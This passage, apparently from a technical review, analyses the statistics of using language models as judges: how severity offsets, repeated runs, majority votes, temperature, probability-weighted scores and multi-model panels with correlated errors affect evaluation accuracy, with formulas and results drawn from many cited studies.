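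The paper illustrates the need for the second step with a judge that has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 judges had such a gap. Among those with a correlation of at least 0.80, the lowest kappa was 0.71, probably because judges with a reference and a three-level scale have little room to differ in severity. An agreement test would have been far more informative on Sunkavalli's essays, where judges had no reference and a much finer scale.

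The threshold of 0.80, like the label "very strong", comes from a guide to describing correlations in words. Such labels are fairly arbitrary. MedCalc, a statistics program, cites a scale for Lin's coefficient on which anything below 0.90 is "poor". The size of the errors is more useful to know. When r is 0.80, the typical error is √(1 − 0.80²), or 0.6, of the standard deviation of the yardstick's scores, even after the best possible linear correction. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and each judge passes half the answers, the judges will disagree on about one answer in five. That is too much disagreement for certifying individual answers, but the scores may be good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers.

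### When an offset does no harm

Many evaluators only want to know which answer or model is better. If the same judge scores everything, adding a constant to all its scores or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change any ranking. If F = a + bB and b is positive, each model's average under F is a plus b times its average under B, so the models stay in the same order. Llama 3.3 70B and Sonnet 4.6 would be about equally useful for ranking Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, despite the 219 points between them.

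Severity also matters little when several judges all score the same answers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve models graded one another's answers. Removing each judge's estimated offset left the top five in the same order and moved no model by more than one place. The offsets had presumably almost cancelled out already, because nearly the same judges had graded every model.

Score offsets between judges don't cancel out when different judges grade different models. If an evaluator scored last year's models with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, the new models would start 133 points behind on an essay test like Sunkavalli's. An offset can also depend on which model wrote the answer, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured Google's model in the tool-calling test.

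Uneven compression can change the order of averages even with a single judge. In the earlier example, F ranked every answer correctly but still put P below Q, because it shrank the gap between P's best answer and Q's answers from five points to one. P's best answer therefore no longer made up for its bad one.

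## Averaging repeated scores from one judge

Anchoring corrects a judge's severity. Another common remedy is to run the judge several times on the same prompt and average the scores, which reduces random error, the part that changes from run to run. Averaging also tends to raise the correlation between F and B. It helps more when random error makes up more of the judge's total error.

### Four parts of a score

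Write the score that a judge gives answer i on run j as

F_ij = T_i + s + e_i + u_ij.

T_i is the true quality of the answer, and s is the judge's severity, which is the same for every answer (negative for a harsh judge, positive for a lenient one). The persistent error e_i is specific to the answer and recurs whenever the same prompt is run. The sampling error u_ij changes between runs and averages to zero over many of them.

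Suppose the $7,000 answer to the lease question deserves a 4 out of 10. The judge scores every answer one point too high, and it gives this one two more points because it overlooks the miscounted months. Five runs return 7, 8, 6, 8 and 6. Their average is 7, and the average of 5,000 runs would also be about 7.

If the sampling errors are independent and have a variance of σ_u², the sum of k of them has a variance of kσ_u². Averaging divides the sum by k and therefore its variance by k², which leaves σ_u²/k. The other three parts are the same on every run, so averaging doesn't change them. The average squared error over many answers is then

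s² + σ_e² + σ_u²/k,

where σ_e² is the variance of the persistent errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

### What averaging does to the correlation

Severity doesn't affect a correlation, so only the other parts matter here. Let σ_p² be the variance, across answers, of the judge's long-run average scores. The reliability of a single run is

R = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_u²).

Replacing σ_u² with σ_u²/k gives the reliability of an average of k runs, known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

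R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Persistent errors count as real differences in quality when reliability is calculated, because both recur in repeated scores. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each one the same score both times, which is perfect reliability whether or not the scores were right.

Sampling error in either set of scores pulls their correlation toward zero. If c is the correlation between the long-run averages of the two judges, the attenuation formula gives the correlation that an evaluator will observe:

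r = c × √(R_F × R_B).

Now keep B as it is and average k runs of F. Only R_F changes, from R to R_k, so dividing the new correlation by the old one gives

r_k = r_1 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)R)).

As k grows, r_k approaches r_1/√R. The table starts from a single-run correlation of 0.50 and shows the effect for three levels of reliability.

| Reliability of one run | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Ceiling |
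|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

A single-run correlation of 0.50 can therefore come from an erratic judge whose average scores mostly agree with B, or from a steady judge whose average scores don't. Averaging helps the erratic judge a lot but barely helps the steady one.

Sampling error in B lowers the correlation in the same way. If B comes from single runs with a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling of 0.65 in the middle row already includes a factor of √0.8. Averaging many runs of B as well would raise the ceiling to 0.72. But a wrong reference is wrong on every run, so averaging B doesn't remove the errors it causes.

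Human scores are noisy too. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, the best judge's correlation with one trained marker ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across essay sets. A second trained marker's correlation with the first was only 0.62 to 0.77, so a judge that reached a seemingly mediocre 0.65 on these essays would be doing about as well as a second human.

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives a typical example of the Spearman–Brown formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to an astrodynamics problem five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the average of five. This matches the formula exactly but doesn't confirm it, because the standard calculation for an average of five uses the same assumptions.

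*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of how language models recommend brands, tested the formula on three datasets from other research. It estimated the variances from the first ten runs, predicted the reliability of averages over different numbers of runs, and compared those predictions with the correlation between separate sets of runs. Of the 39 predictions, 37 fully met the criterion of a difference of at most 0.05. The datasets contain models' repeated answers to political questionnaires and benchmark questions rather than grades. But the formula only requires that repeated runs behave like independent draws, which is probably true of judges too.

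### Majority votes

When the judge returns a verdict instead of a score, the evaluator can take a majority vote. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that the majority of k runs is right (with k odd) is

P_k = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. With p = 0.7, five votes raise the chance of a right verdict to 84%. With p = 0.4, they lower it to 32%. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more certain, so it helps on answers that the judge usually gets right and does harm on the others.

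A judge's overall accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose p is 0.7 for half of the answers and 0.4 for the other half. A single run is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 runs 58%, and a majority of 25 runs 57%. As more votes are added, accuracy approaches 50%, because the majority is right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found both effects. The judges decided whether a long research report, or the record of a coding agent's work, met a single criterion. People labelled every case independently of the judges. Six judges each gave nine verdicts per criterion at temperature 1. The table shows how voting changed their balanced accuracy on the coding records, in percentage points.

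| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. On the research reports, where single verdicts were already more accurate, no judge gained more than 1.2 points.

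Majority voting made GPT-OSS-120B less accurate because its errors were so consistent. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria. On those criteria, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time. A majority of nine was never right, but only because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to sort the criteria into groups. The size of the overall drop is less certain because the test used only about 170 coding criteria. The smallest of the four categories had about 18 of them, so one changed verdict there could move the total by more than a point.

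In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez measured how much new information each extra verdict provides. Seven open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, gave ten verdicts on each of 250 answers, both with the reference and without it. If ρ is the share of the variance in verdicts that persists between runs, among answers with the same correct verdict, then k verdicts are worth

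k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This has the same form as the expression under the root above, but ρ measures how much of the judge's *error* persists, while R also counts real differences in quality.

On the easier of the two question sets, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-8B with the reference, three verdicts were equivalent to 1.24 independent ones and ten to 1.35, and no number of verdicts would exceed 1.41. An evaluator who treated ten verdicts as independent would typically underestimate the standard error by a factor of 2.7.

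A simulation in the same paper applies this to majority votes from a judge that passes 15% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. In the simulation, 30% of the answers are correct.

| Persistent share of the error (ρ) | One verdict right | Majority of ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 86% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

The estimated pass rate improves just as little. In a single run, the judge passes 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 90% = 37.5% of the answers, although only 30% are correct. Majority voting removes this gap of about 7.5 points when the errors are independent, but only reduces it to 6.6 points when ρ is 0.5.

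The judges without a reference did worse on the harder question set, where all seven passed wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. No amount of voting could have made their verdicts useful. These are small models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, and the sample contained only about 24 correct answers, so the result may not hold for stronger judges. But it shows that repeated scoring can't replace a missing reference when the judge can't answer the question correctly itself.

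### Close pairs and varied essays

Two studies seem to disagree about how much repetition helps. Yagubyan ran 50 comparisons of each of 29 pairs, and 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. To find out how many comparisons are enough, Yagubyan drew smaller random samples from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Pairs | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
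|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 pairs with few dissenting verdicts | 1 | 3 |
| 15 pairs with many | 15 | More than 50 |

A single trial matched the majority verdict from 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that a benchmark of 100 questions would contain about 14 incorrect outcomes if the judge ran once per question. But the majority is only the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong, and when two answers are equally good, neither verdict is correct. Running 11 trials makes the result repeatable, but the experiment didn't test whether it also makes the result more accurate.

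Sunkavalli's essay study, in which twelve judges scored the same Portuguese essays three times each, points the other way. Because every judge scored every essay, Sunkavalli could divide the variance in the scores by source. Four of the sources make one judge's score differ from the panel's average for the same essay:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall severity | 4,048 |
| Extra severity on particular essay topics | 245 |
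| The judge's own view of particular essays | 3,471 |
| Changes from run to run | 1,877 |

Repetition reduces only the last line, which is 19.5% of the total of 9,641. On the 1,000-point scale, a single run's score typically differs from the panel average by √9,641, or 98 points. This difference falls to 92 points with three runs, 89 with ten and 88 with infinitely many. Removing the judge's severity would reduce it to 75 points with only one run. These figures don't include errors that all twelve judges share, so the random part is probably less than 19.5% of the total error.

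Excluding severity, as Zhang and Martinez's ρ does, about two-thirds of the error variance in the essay scores was persistent, which is within the range they found for verdicts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own applications, where the choice of judge usually caused most of the variance and further repeats mattered much less.

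Averaging three runs didn't make the essay judges as accurate as a trained person. Sunkavalli compared their typical error on the English essays with the typical difference between the two human markers. The best judge's error was slightly smaller than that difference on one essay set (2.63 points against 2.74) and clearly larger on the other three. On one of those three, the best judge's error was 3.54 points, compared with a difference of 1.88 between the markers.

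The two studies' results differ mainly because of the answers they used. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and both sets averaged above 9 out of 10. Sunkavalli's essays ranged from very weak to very strong. Reliability depends on the size of the sampling error relative to the differences between answers, so the same amount of error can look large in one study and small in the other.

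In Sunkavalli's figures, the sampling error of one essay score has a standard deviation of √1,877, or 43 points, so the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 61 points. If the judge's long-run averages for two essays are 100 points apart, scoring each essay once ranks them in the same order as those averages 95% of the time. If the averages are 10 points apart, this falls to 56%, and the judge would need to average about 100 scores per essay to reach 95%.

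The table gives the reliability of a single run in three studies, the number of runs needed to raise it to about 0.90, and the most that averaging F could add to a correlation. The figure for the essays is calculated from Sunkavalli's variances.

| Judge and material | Reliability of one run | Runs for about 0.90 | Largest rise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, similar answers | 0.58 | 7 | 32% |
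| Gemini 2.5 Pro, astrodynamics | 0.75 | 3 | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, similar answers | 0.77 | 3 | 14% |
| Essay judges, on average | 0.91 | 1 | 5% |

Other differences between the studies also matter. Some of Yagubyan's dissenting verdicts came from shuffling the answers, and Yagubyan ran the judges at temperature 1, while Sunkavalli used 0.7. Consistency depends on the task too. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), judges agreed with themselves much less on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, than when checking summaries. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

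### Setting the temperature to zero

Lowering the temperature also makes scores steadier, and it takes less compute than averaging. A temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving an answer a 7, a 35% chance of giving it an 8 and a 5% chance of giving it a 6. At a temperature of 0.5, these chances become about 74%, 25% and 1%, and at zero the judge always returns 7.

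But the judge's average score at temperature 1 is 0.6 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.3, while at temperature zero it is 7. Running the judge again at temperature zero can't correct this 0.3 error, because every run ignores the chance of a 6 or an 8, which averaging at temperature 1 takes into account.

Verdicts are much more consistent at temperature zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same verdict on a rerun more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In Yagubyan's experiment, the share of dissenting verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though the verdicts on one pair still split evenly at temperature zero. Scores from GPT-4o Mini, the judge in *MÖVE*, also varied slightly at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The typical spread of ten scores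 for the same item was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while three different judges differed from one another by two to four times as much.

Accuracy seems to change very little with temperature. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that two judges' agreement with human ratings was almost the same at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. When Sunkavalli reran the essay judges at temperature zero, run-to-run variance fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge. But no judge's average mark moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so harsh judges remained harsh.

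Temperature zero is useful when an evaluator needs a result that others can reproduce. Averaging at temperature zero mostly wastes money because the runs are nearly identical, so it makes sense to average at an ordinary temperature instead.

### Weighting each score by its probability

If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can calculate the long-run average without sampling at all:

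S = Σ n × p(n),

where p(n) is the probability that the judge's next piece of text is the score n. In the example above, S is 7.3 after one call. The idea isn't new. G-Eval, a judging method from 2023, already combined written reasoning with the model's probabilities.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains that the most likely score can hide a judge's preference between two answers. Suppose another answer also has a 60% probability of getting a 7, but a 35% probability of getting a 6 and a 5% probability of getting an 8. A judge at temperature zero gives both answers a 7, but the weighted scores are 7.3 and 6.7 because the judge leans toward the first answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge and test.

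For yes-or-no verdicts, the corresponding score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this score as the baseline for judges whose internal workings the evaluator can't see, because a single sampled verdict discards most of the information about which answers the judge considers better. For example, an answer with a 95% chance of passing and one with a 55% chance will often both get a "yes".

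*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested weighted scores on judges without references, whose ordinary scores were very unstable. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, the steadiest of twelve judges gave its most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time, and some did so less than 50% of the time. The table compares ordinary scores from 1 to 10 with weighted scores on two measures. The first is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties broken at random. The second is the rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking of responses from 22 models.

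| Judge | Pairs, ordinary | Pairs, weighted | Ranking, ordinary | Ranking, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Weighted scores helped three of these judges, partly because such scores rarely tie. The same three judges did about equally well with both methods when the test was correlation with ratings on a five-point scale. But Qwen3 14B's weighted scores ranked the responses slightly backward, which the paper attributes to poorly calibrated probabilities. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, produced no usable weighted scores because it didn't follow the prompt for them. An evaluator should therefore compare weighted scores with ordinary ones on some labelled answers before relying on them.

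The method is harder to use when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. Once the judge has written that an answer deserves a 7, it puts nearly all the probability on 7, even if different reasoning would have led it to another score. The evaluator then has to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the resulting scores, which is the repeated sampling the method was meant to avoid. This may be why, in *Judgment Distribution*, judges whose scores were weighted averages did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Some providers also don't return probabilities, or return them only for the 20 most likely tokens.

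At best, the method reproduces the average of infinitely many runs, which still includes the judge's severity and persistent errors.

### Choosing the number of runs

No single number of runs suits every judge and task. *The Dice Roll Method* tested a fixed number and found that it didn't carry over from one dataset to another. It recommends a small pilot instead, which for a judge would work like this:

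1. Take a few dozen answers that are typical of those the judge will score, and run the judge ten times on each.
2. Average the variance between runs of the same answer to get σ_u². Compute the variance of the answers' ten-run averages, and subtract σ_u²/10 to get σ_p².
3. Calculate R, choose a target reliability R*, and solve the Spearman–Brown formula for k:

k = R*(1 − R) / (R(1 − R*)).

If a single run has a reliability of R = 0.6, averaging three runs is enough to reach 0.80, and averaging six is enough to reach 0.90. The answers in the pilot have to be as close to one another in quality as those in real use, because a wider spread would raise R and make the estimated number of runs too low.

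The rule is different when the evaluator only wants a model's average score over many questions. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average is σ_p²/n + σ_u²/(nk). For a fixed number of calls, nk and the second term are constant, but the first term shrinks as n grows. One run on each of 500 questions therefore gives a more precise average than five runs on each of 100. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* followed this reasoning and used single runs for its main results, because it scored many solutions from each model.

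New questions usually cost more than repeated calls, though. If adding a question costs q times as much as one call to the judge, the most economical number of runs is

k = √(q × (1 − R)/R).

For R = 0.6 and q = 50, this gives about six runs. For R = 0.9, it gives two.

Evaluators can also give more runs to answers whose scores vary more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) divides a fixed number of runs among the answers to minimise the largest error in any answer's estimated average score. It does this by keeping σ_i²/k_i roughly equal across answers, where σ_i² is the variance of answer i's scores and k_i is its number of runs. An answer whose scores have twice the standard deviation therefore gets about four times as many runs. The method estimates the variances as scores come in, and assumes an answer's variance is high until there are enough scores to show otherwise.

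For verdicts, three to five votes are a reasonable start, and more are worth collecting only if those votes are split. If a comparison is still close to even after ten or so votes, the judge barely distinguishes between the answers, and recording a tie makes more sense than paying for another 50 runs.

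## Averaging over prompts and over different judge models

A judge's persistent errors may disappear if the prompt or the model changes. For example, a judge that misses the miscounted months in the $7,000 lease answer might detect them with a reworded prompt, and a different model might count them correctly. Averaging over prompts or models can reduce errors that repeated sampling can't, as long as the other prompts and models don't lead to the same mistake.

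### The variance of a panel's average

Suppose m judges score the same answer, each judge's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c. The variance of the summed errors consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (m − 1)c)/m.

This equals cσ² + (1 − c)σ²/m. Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows, so the variance never falls below cσ². With five judges and c = 0.5, the panel's error variance is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 60%, of one judge's. It would be 20% if the five judges' errors were independent. With a hundred judges and c = 0.5, it would still be 50.5%.

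A panel of m judges with correlation c does as well as m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent judges, the same formula as for repeated verdicts from one judge. With c = 0.5, five judges do as well as 1.67 independent ones, and no panel, however large, does better than 1/c, or two.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate. If one judge has an error variance of 1, another has 4 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of their scores has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2)/4 = 1.75, so using the first judge alone would be more accurate.

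### Four calls to one judge or one call to each of four

Based on the variance components in Sunkavalli's essay study, averaging four calls to one judge would reduce only the run-to-run variance, leaving a total of 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877/4, or about 8,230. Averaging one call to each of four judges would divide every component by four, leaving 9,641/4, or about 2,410. With the same number of calls, the typical error would fall from 91 points to 49 on the 1,000-point scale.

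But both figures measure distance from the average judge, so they leave out errors the judges share, such as harshness. On average, the twelve judges marked essays 88 points lower than the human markers did. Sunkavalli also reports each judge's error against the human marks, so we can estimate the missing part. With three runs per judge, the average squared error was about 37,080, of which distance from the average judge explains only 8,390. The other 28,690 comes from the judges' shared errors and from inconsistency in the human marks. The table adds this 28,690 to both options.

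| Four calls | Typical distance from the average judge | Typical distance from the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| All to one judge | 91 | 192 |
| One to each of four judges | 49 | 176 |

Using four judges cuts the first distance by 46% but the second by only 8%. In the panel formula, c is about 0.75 here if the common harshness counts as error. Anchoring to human scores could remove the 88 points of common harshness, but adding more judges of this kind couldn't.

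### Measured correlations

Researchers measure c for verdicts by comparing the verdicts with trusted labels and correlating the judges' mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with frontier models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used a large panel to check labels for online shopping.

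| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

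Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one chosen by the majority of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli predicted for independent judges. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an evaluator needs labels to find out which judge is best. On the first dataset, the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random, because the average judge was right only 67.5% of the time.

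More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' test on pairs from RewardBench, the GPT, Claude and Grok models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40).

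Adding five open models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the open models were much less accurate. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number of judges therefore shows how redundant a panel's members are, but not how accurate their majority vote will be.

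Repeated samples from one judge are even more redundant. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between samples from the same Qwen3 judge and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one sample, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independent errors would predict.

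A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted grade and write no text. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked how often three LLM judges gave the same wrong grade. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they measured how often each LLM judge gave that grade to other answers with the same criterion and correct grade.

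| Decision model | Errors repeated by the LLM judges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

These figures overstate the usual overlap because they cover only the most confident errors. Human raters had also disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some may not be real errors. Across all of Jev's errors on these datasets, the LLM judges still repeated them 9 to 34 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Taking the median grade of several judges never significantly improved on the most accurate one.

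### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt usually adds less new information than changing the model. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added much more than a new prompt. In Hossain and colleagues' main panel, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. When Kohli reworded the prompt for all nine judges, the panel was still equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason first lowered this to 1.9.

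*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* measured how the choice of judge and the prompt's wording affected scores for 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and differences in how judges scored particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The average effect of the prompt's wording was below 0.5%. But 12.4% came from wordings that affected judges differently, so an evaluator who uses only one judge can't assume that the wording is unimportant.

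The wording of a judge's prompt can matter more at temperature zero. Suppose that at temperature 1, a judge prefers answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero, it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second, so anyone who tries only one wording sees the same verdict on every rerun.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this pattern with 48 wordings of the same instructions. They calculated the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts on the same pair of answers disagree and divided it into parts, correcting for the small number of runs. The table shows three of these parts for Qwen3.6-27B.

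| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same prompt | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.011 | 0.054 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.055 | 0.178 |

The order of the answers mattered more than the wording at both temperatures, so an evaluator who can make only two calls per pair should show the answers in both orders. This cancels a preference for the first position, but it may leave a tie. With four calls, two in each order, the share of two-to-two ties rose from 19% at temperature 1 to 39% at temperature 0.

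Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they all ask the same question. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compared eight sets of instructions for GPT-4.1 on 500 pairs of answers. Rerunning the default instructions at temperature zero changed 21.2% of the outcomes. The share of changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher with another set, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and left out several instructions. Averaging such different prompts may mix a good measurement with a bad one.

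### Weighting judges without labels

A plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. An evaluator with labelled answers could give more weight to the accurate judges, but otherwise the weights have to come from patterns in the judges' own verdicts.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the consistency of each judge's comparisons. Their method gives every answer i a quality s_i and every judge k a noise level d_k, and models the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j as

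1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/d_k)).

A program then finds the values of s and d that best fit all the comparisons. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of qualities is consistent with all three choices, so the program assigns that judge a high noise level and its comparisons count for less.

With eight small open models judging news summaries, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.452 for plain averaging, 0.494 for the ranking model with equal noise levels for all judges, and 0.505 with a separate level for each judge. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting one consistent ranking, and only a little from the weights. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 when the researchers fitted such a ranking to its comparisons alone, but an evaluator without labels wouldn't have known to choose it. Judges' weights correlated fairly well with their accuracy,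 at 0.72.

The method assumes that consistent judges are accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so it would get a high weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, no method can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

Older methods estimate each judge's error rate from how often it agrees with the others. The best known, by Dawid and Skene (1979), assumes that judges' mistakes are independent given the correct label. When Kohli applied it to the nine judges, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. *CARE* (2026) and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead model the dependence between judges.

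Modelling the dependence doesn't show which shared pattern reflects quality. Suppose all the judges respond to both correctness and polish. Shin and Sala (*VoirDire*, 2026) prove for a simple model of this kind that even unlimited scores can't show which is which. To solve this, they edit some answers to change only surface features, for instance by adding formatting or cutting repetition, and have the same judges score both versions. Their method then gives less weight to score patterns that change with the edits.

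This method reached 64.6% accuracy on Chatbot Arena comparisons, compared with 59.6% for the next-best method, though *CARE* did slightly better on one of the twelve datasets. Shin and Sala used labelled examples to choose the edits and settings, so the method isn't entirely label-free. It also detects only the biases that the edits target. If every judge gets the same fact wrong, changing the formatting won't reveal the error.

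### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Suppose an evaluator uses m judges, v prompts per judge and k runs per prompt. If σ_0² is the error variance that all the judges share, σ_J² the part specific to a judge, σ_P² the part specific to a judge's reading of one prompt, and σ_u² the sampling error, the variance of the average error is

σ_0² + σ_J²/m + σ_P²/(mv) + σ_u²/(mvk).

The total number of calls is mvk, so if that total is fixed, the last term is the same however the evaluator divides the calls. The middle terms are smallest when the evaluator uses as many judges as possible, then varies the prompts, and repeats runs last. With ten calls per answer, five judges with two prompts each would be a sensible choice, because the first five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the panel's value. For pairwise comparisons, the two prompts should show the answers in opposite orders.

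*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* estimated that using three judges with three prompts each on its safety benchmark would cut the standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single call per response. Using five prompts and running each eight times would cost 120 times as much as a single call and cut the standard error by only another 5%. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% for pointwise scores, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% for pairwise verdicts.

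This advice assumes that the judges are about equally accurate. If a labelled sample shows that one is clearly better, the evaluator should use that judge alone unless a panel beats it on the same sample.

An evaluator who needs only each model's average score doesn't have to send every answer to every judge. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) let the judges take turns, so each scores an equal share of every model's answers and their differences in severity cancel out. They tested this on MT-Bench with five judges and five calls per question, and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the one the full panel chose with all the data.

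| Use of the five calls | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 27% |
| Five judges take turns over five answers | 20% |

Taking turns reproduces the panel's choice more often for the same number of calls. These figures use the panel's own ranking as the standard, so they can't establish whether the panel chose the right model.

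Extra judges also don't add questions to a test. When Hossain and colleagues treated each vote from ten judges as an independent observation, up to 28% of their simulated tests showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each question once.

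## What consistency and correlation show about correctness

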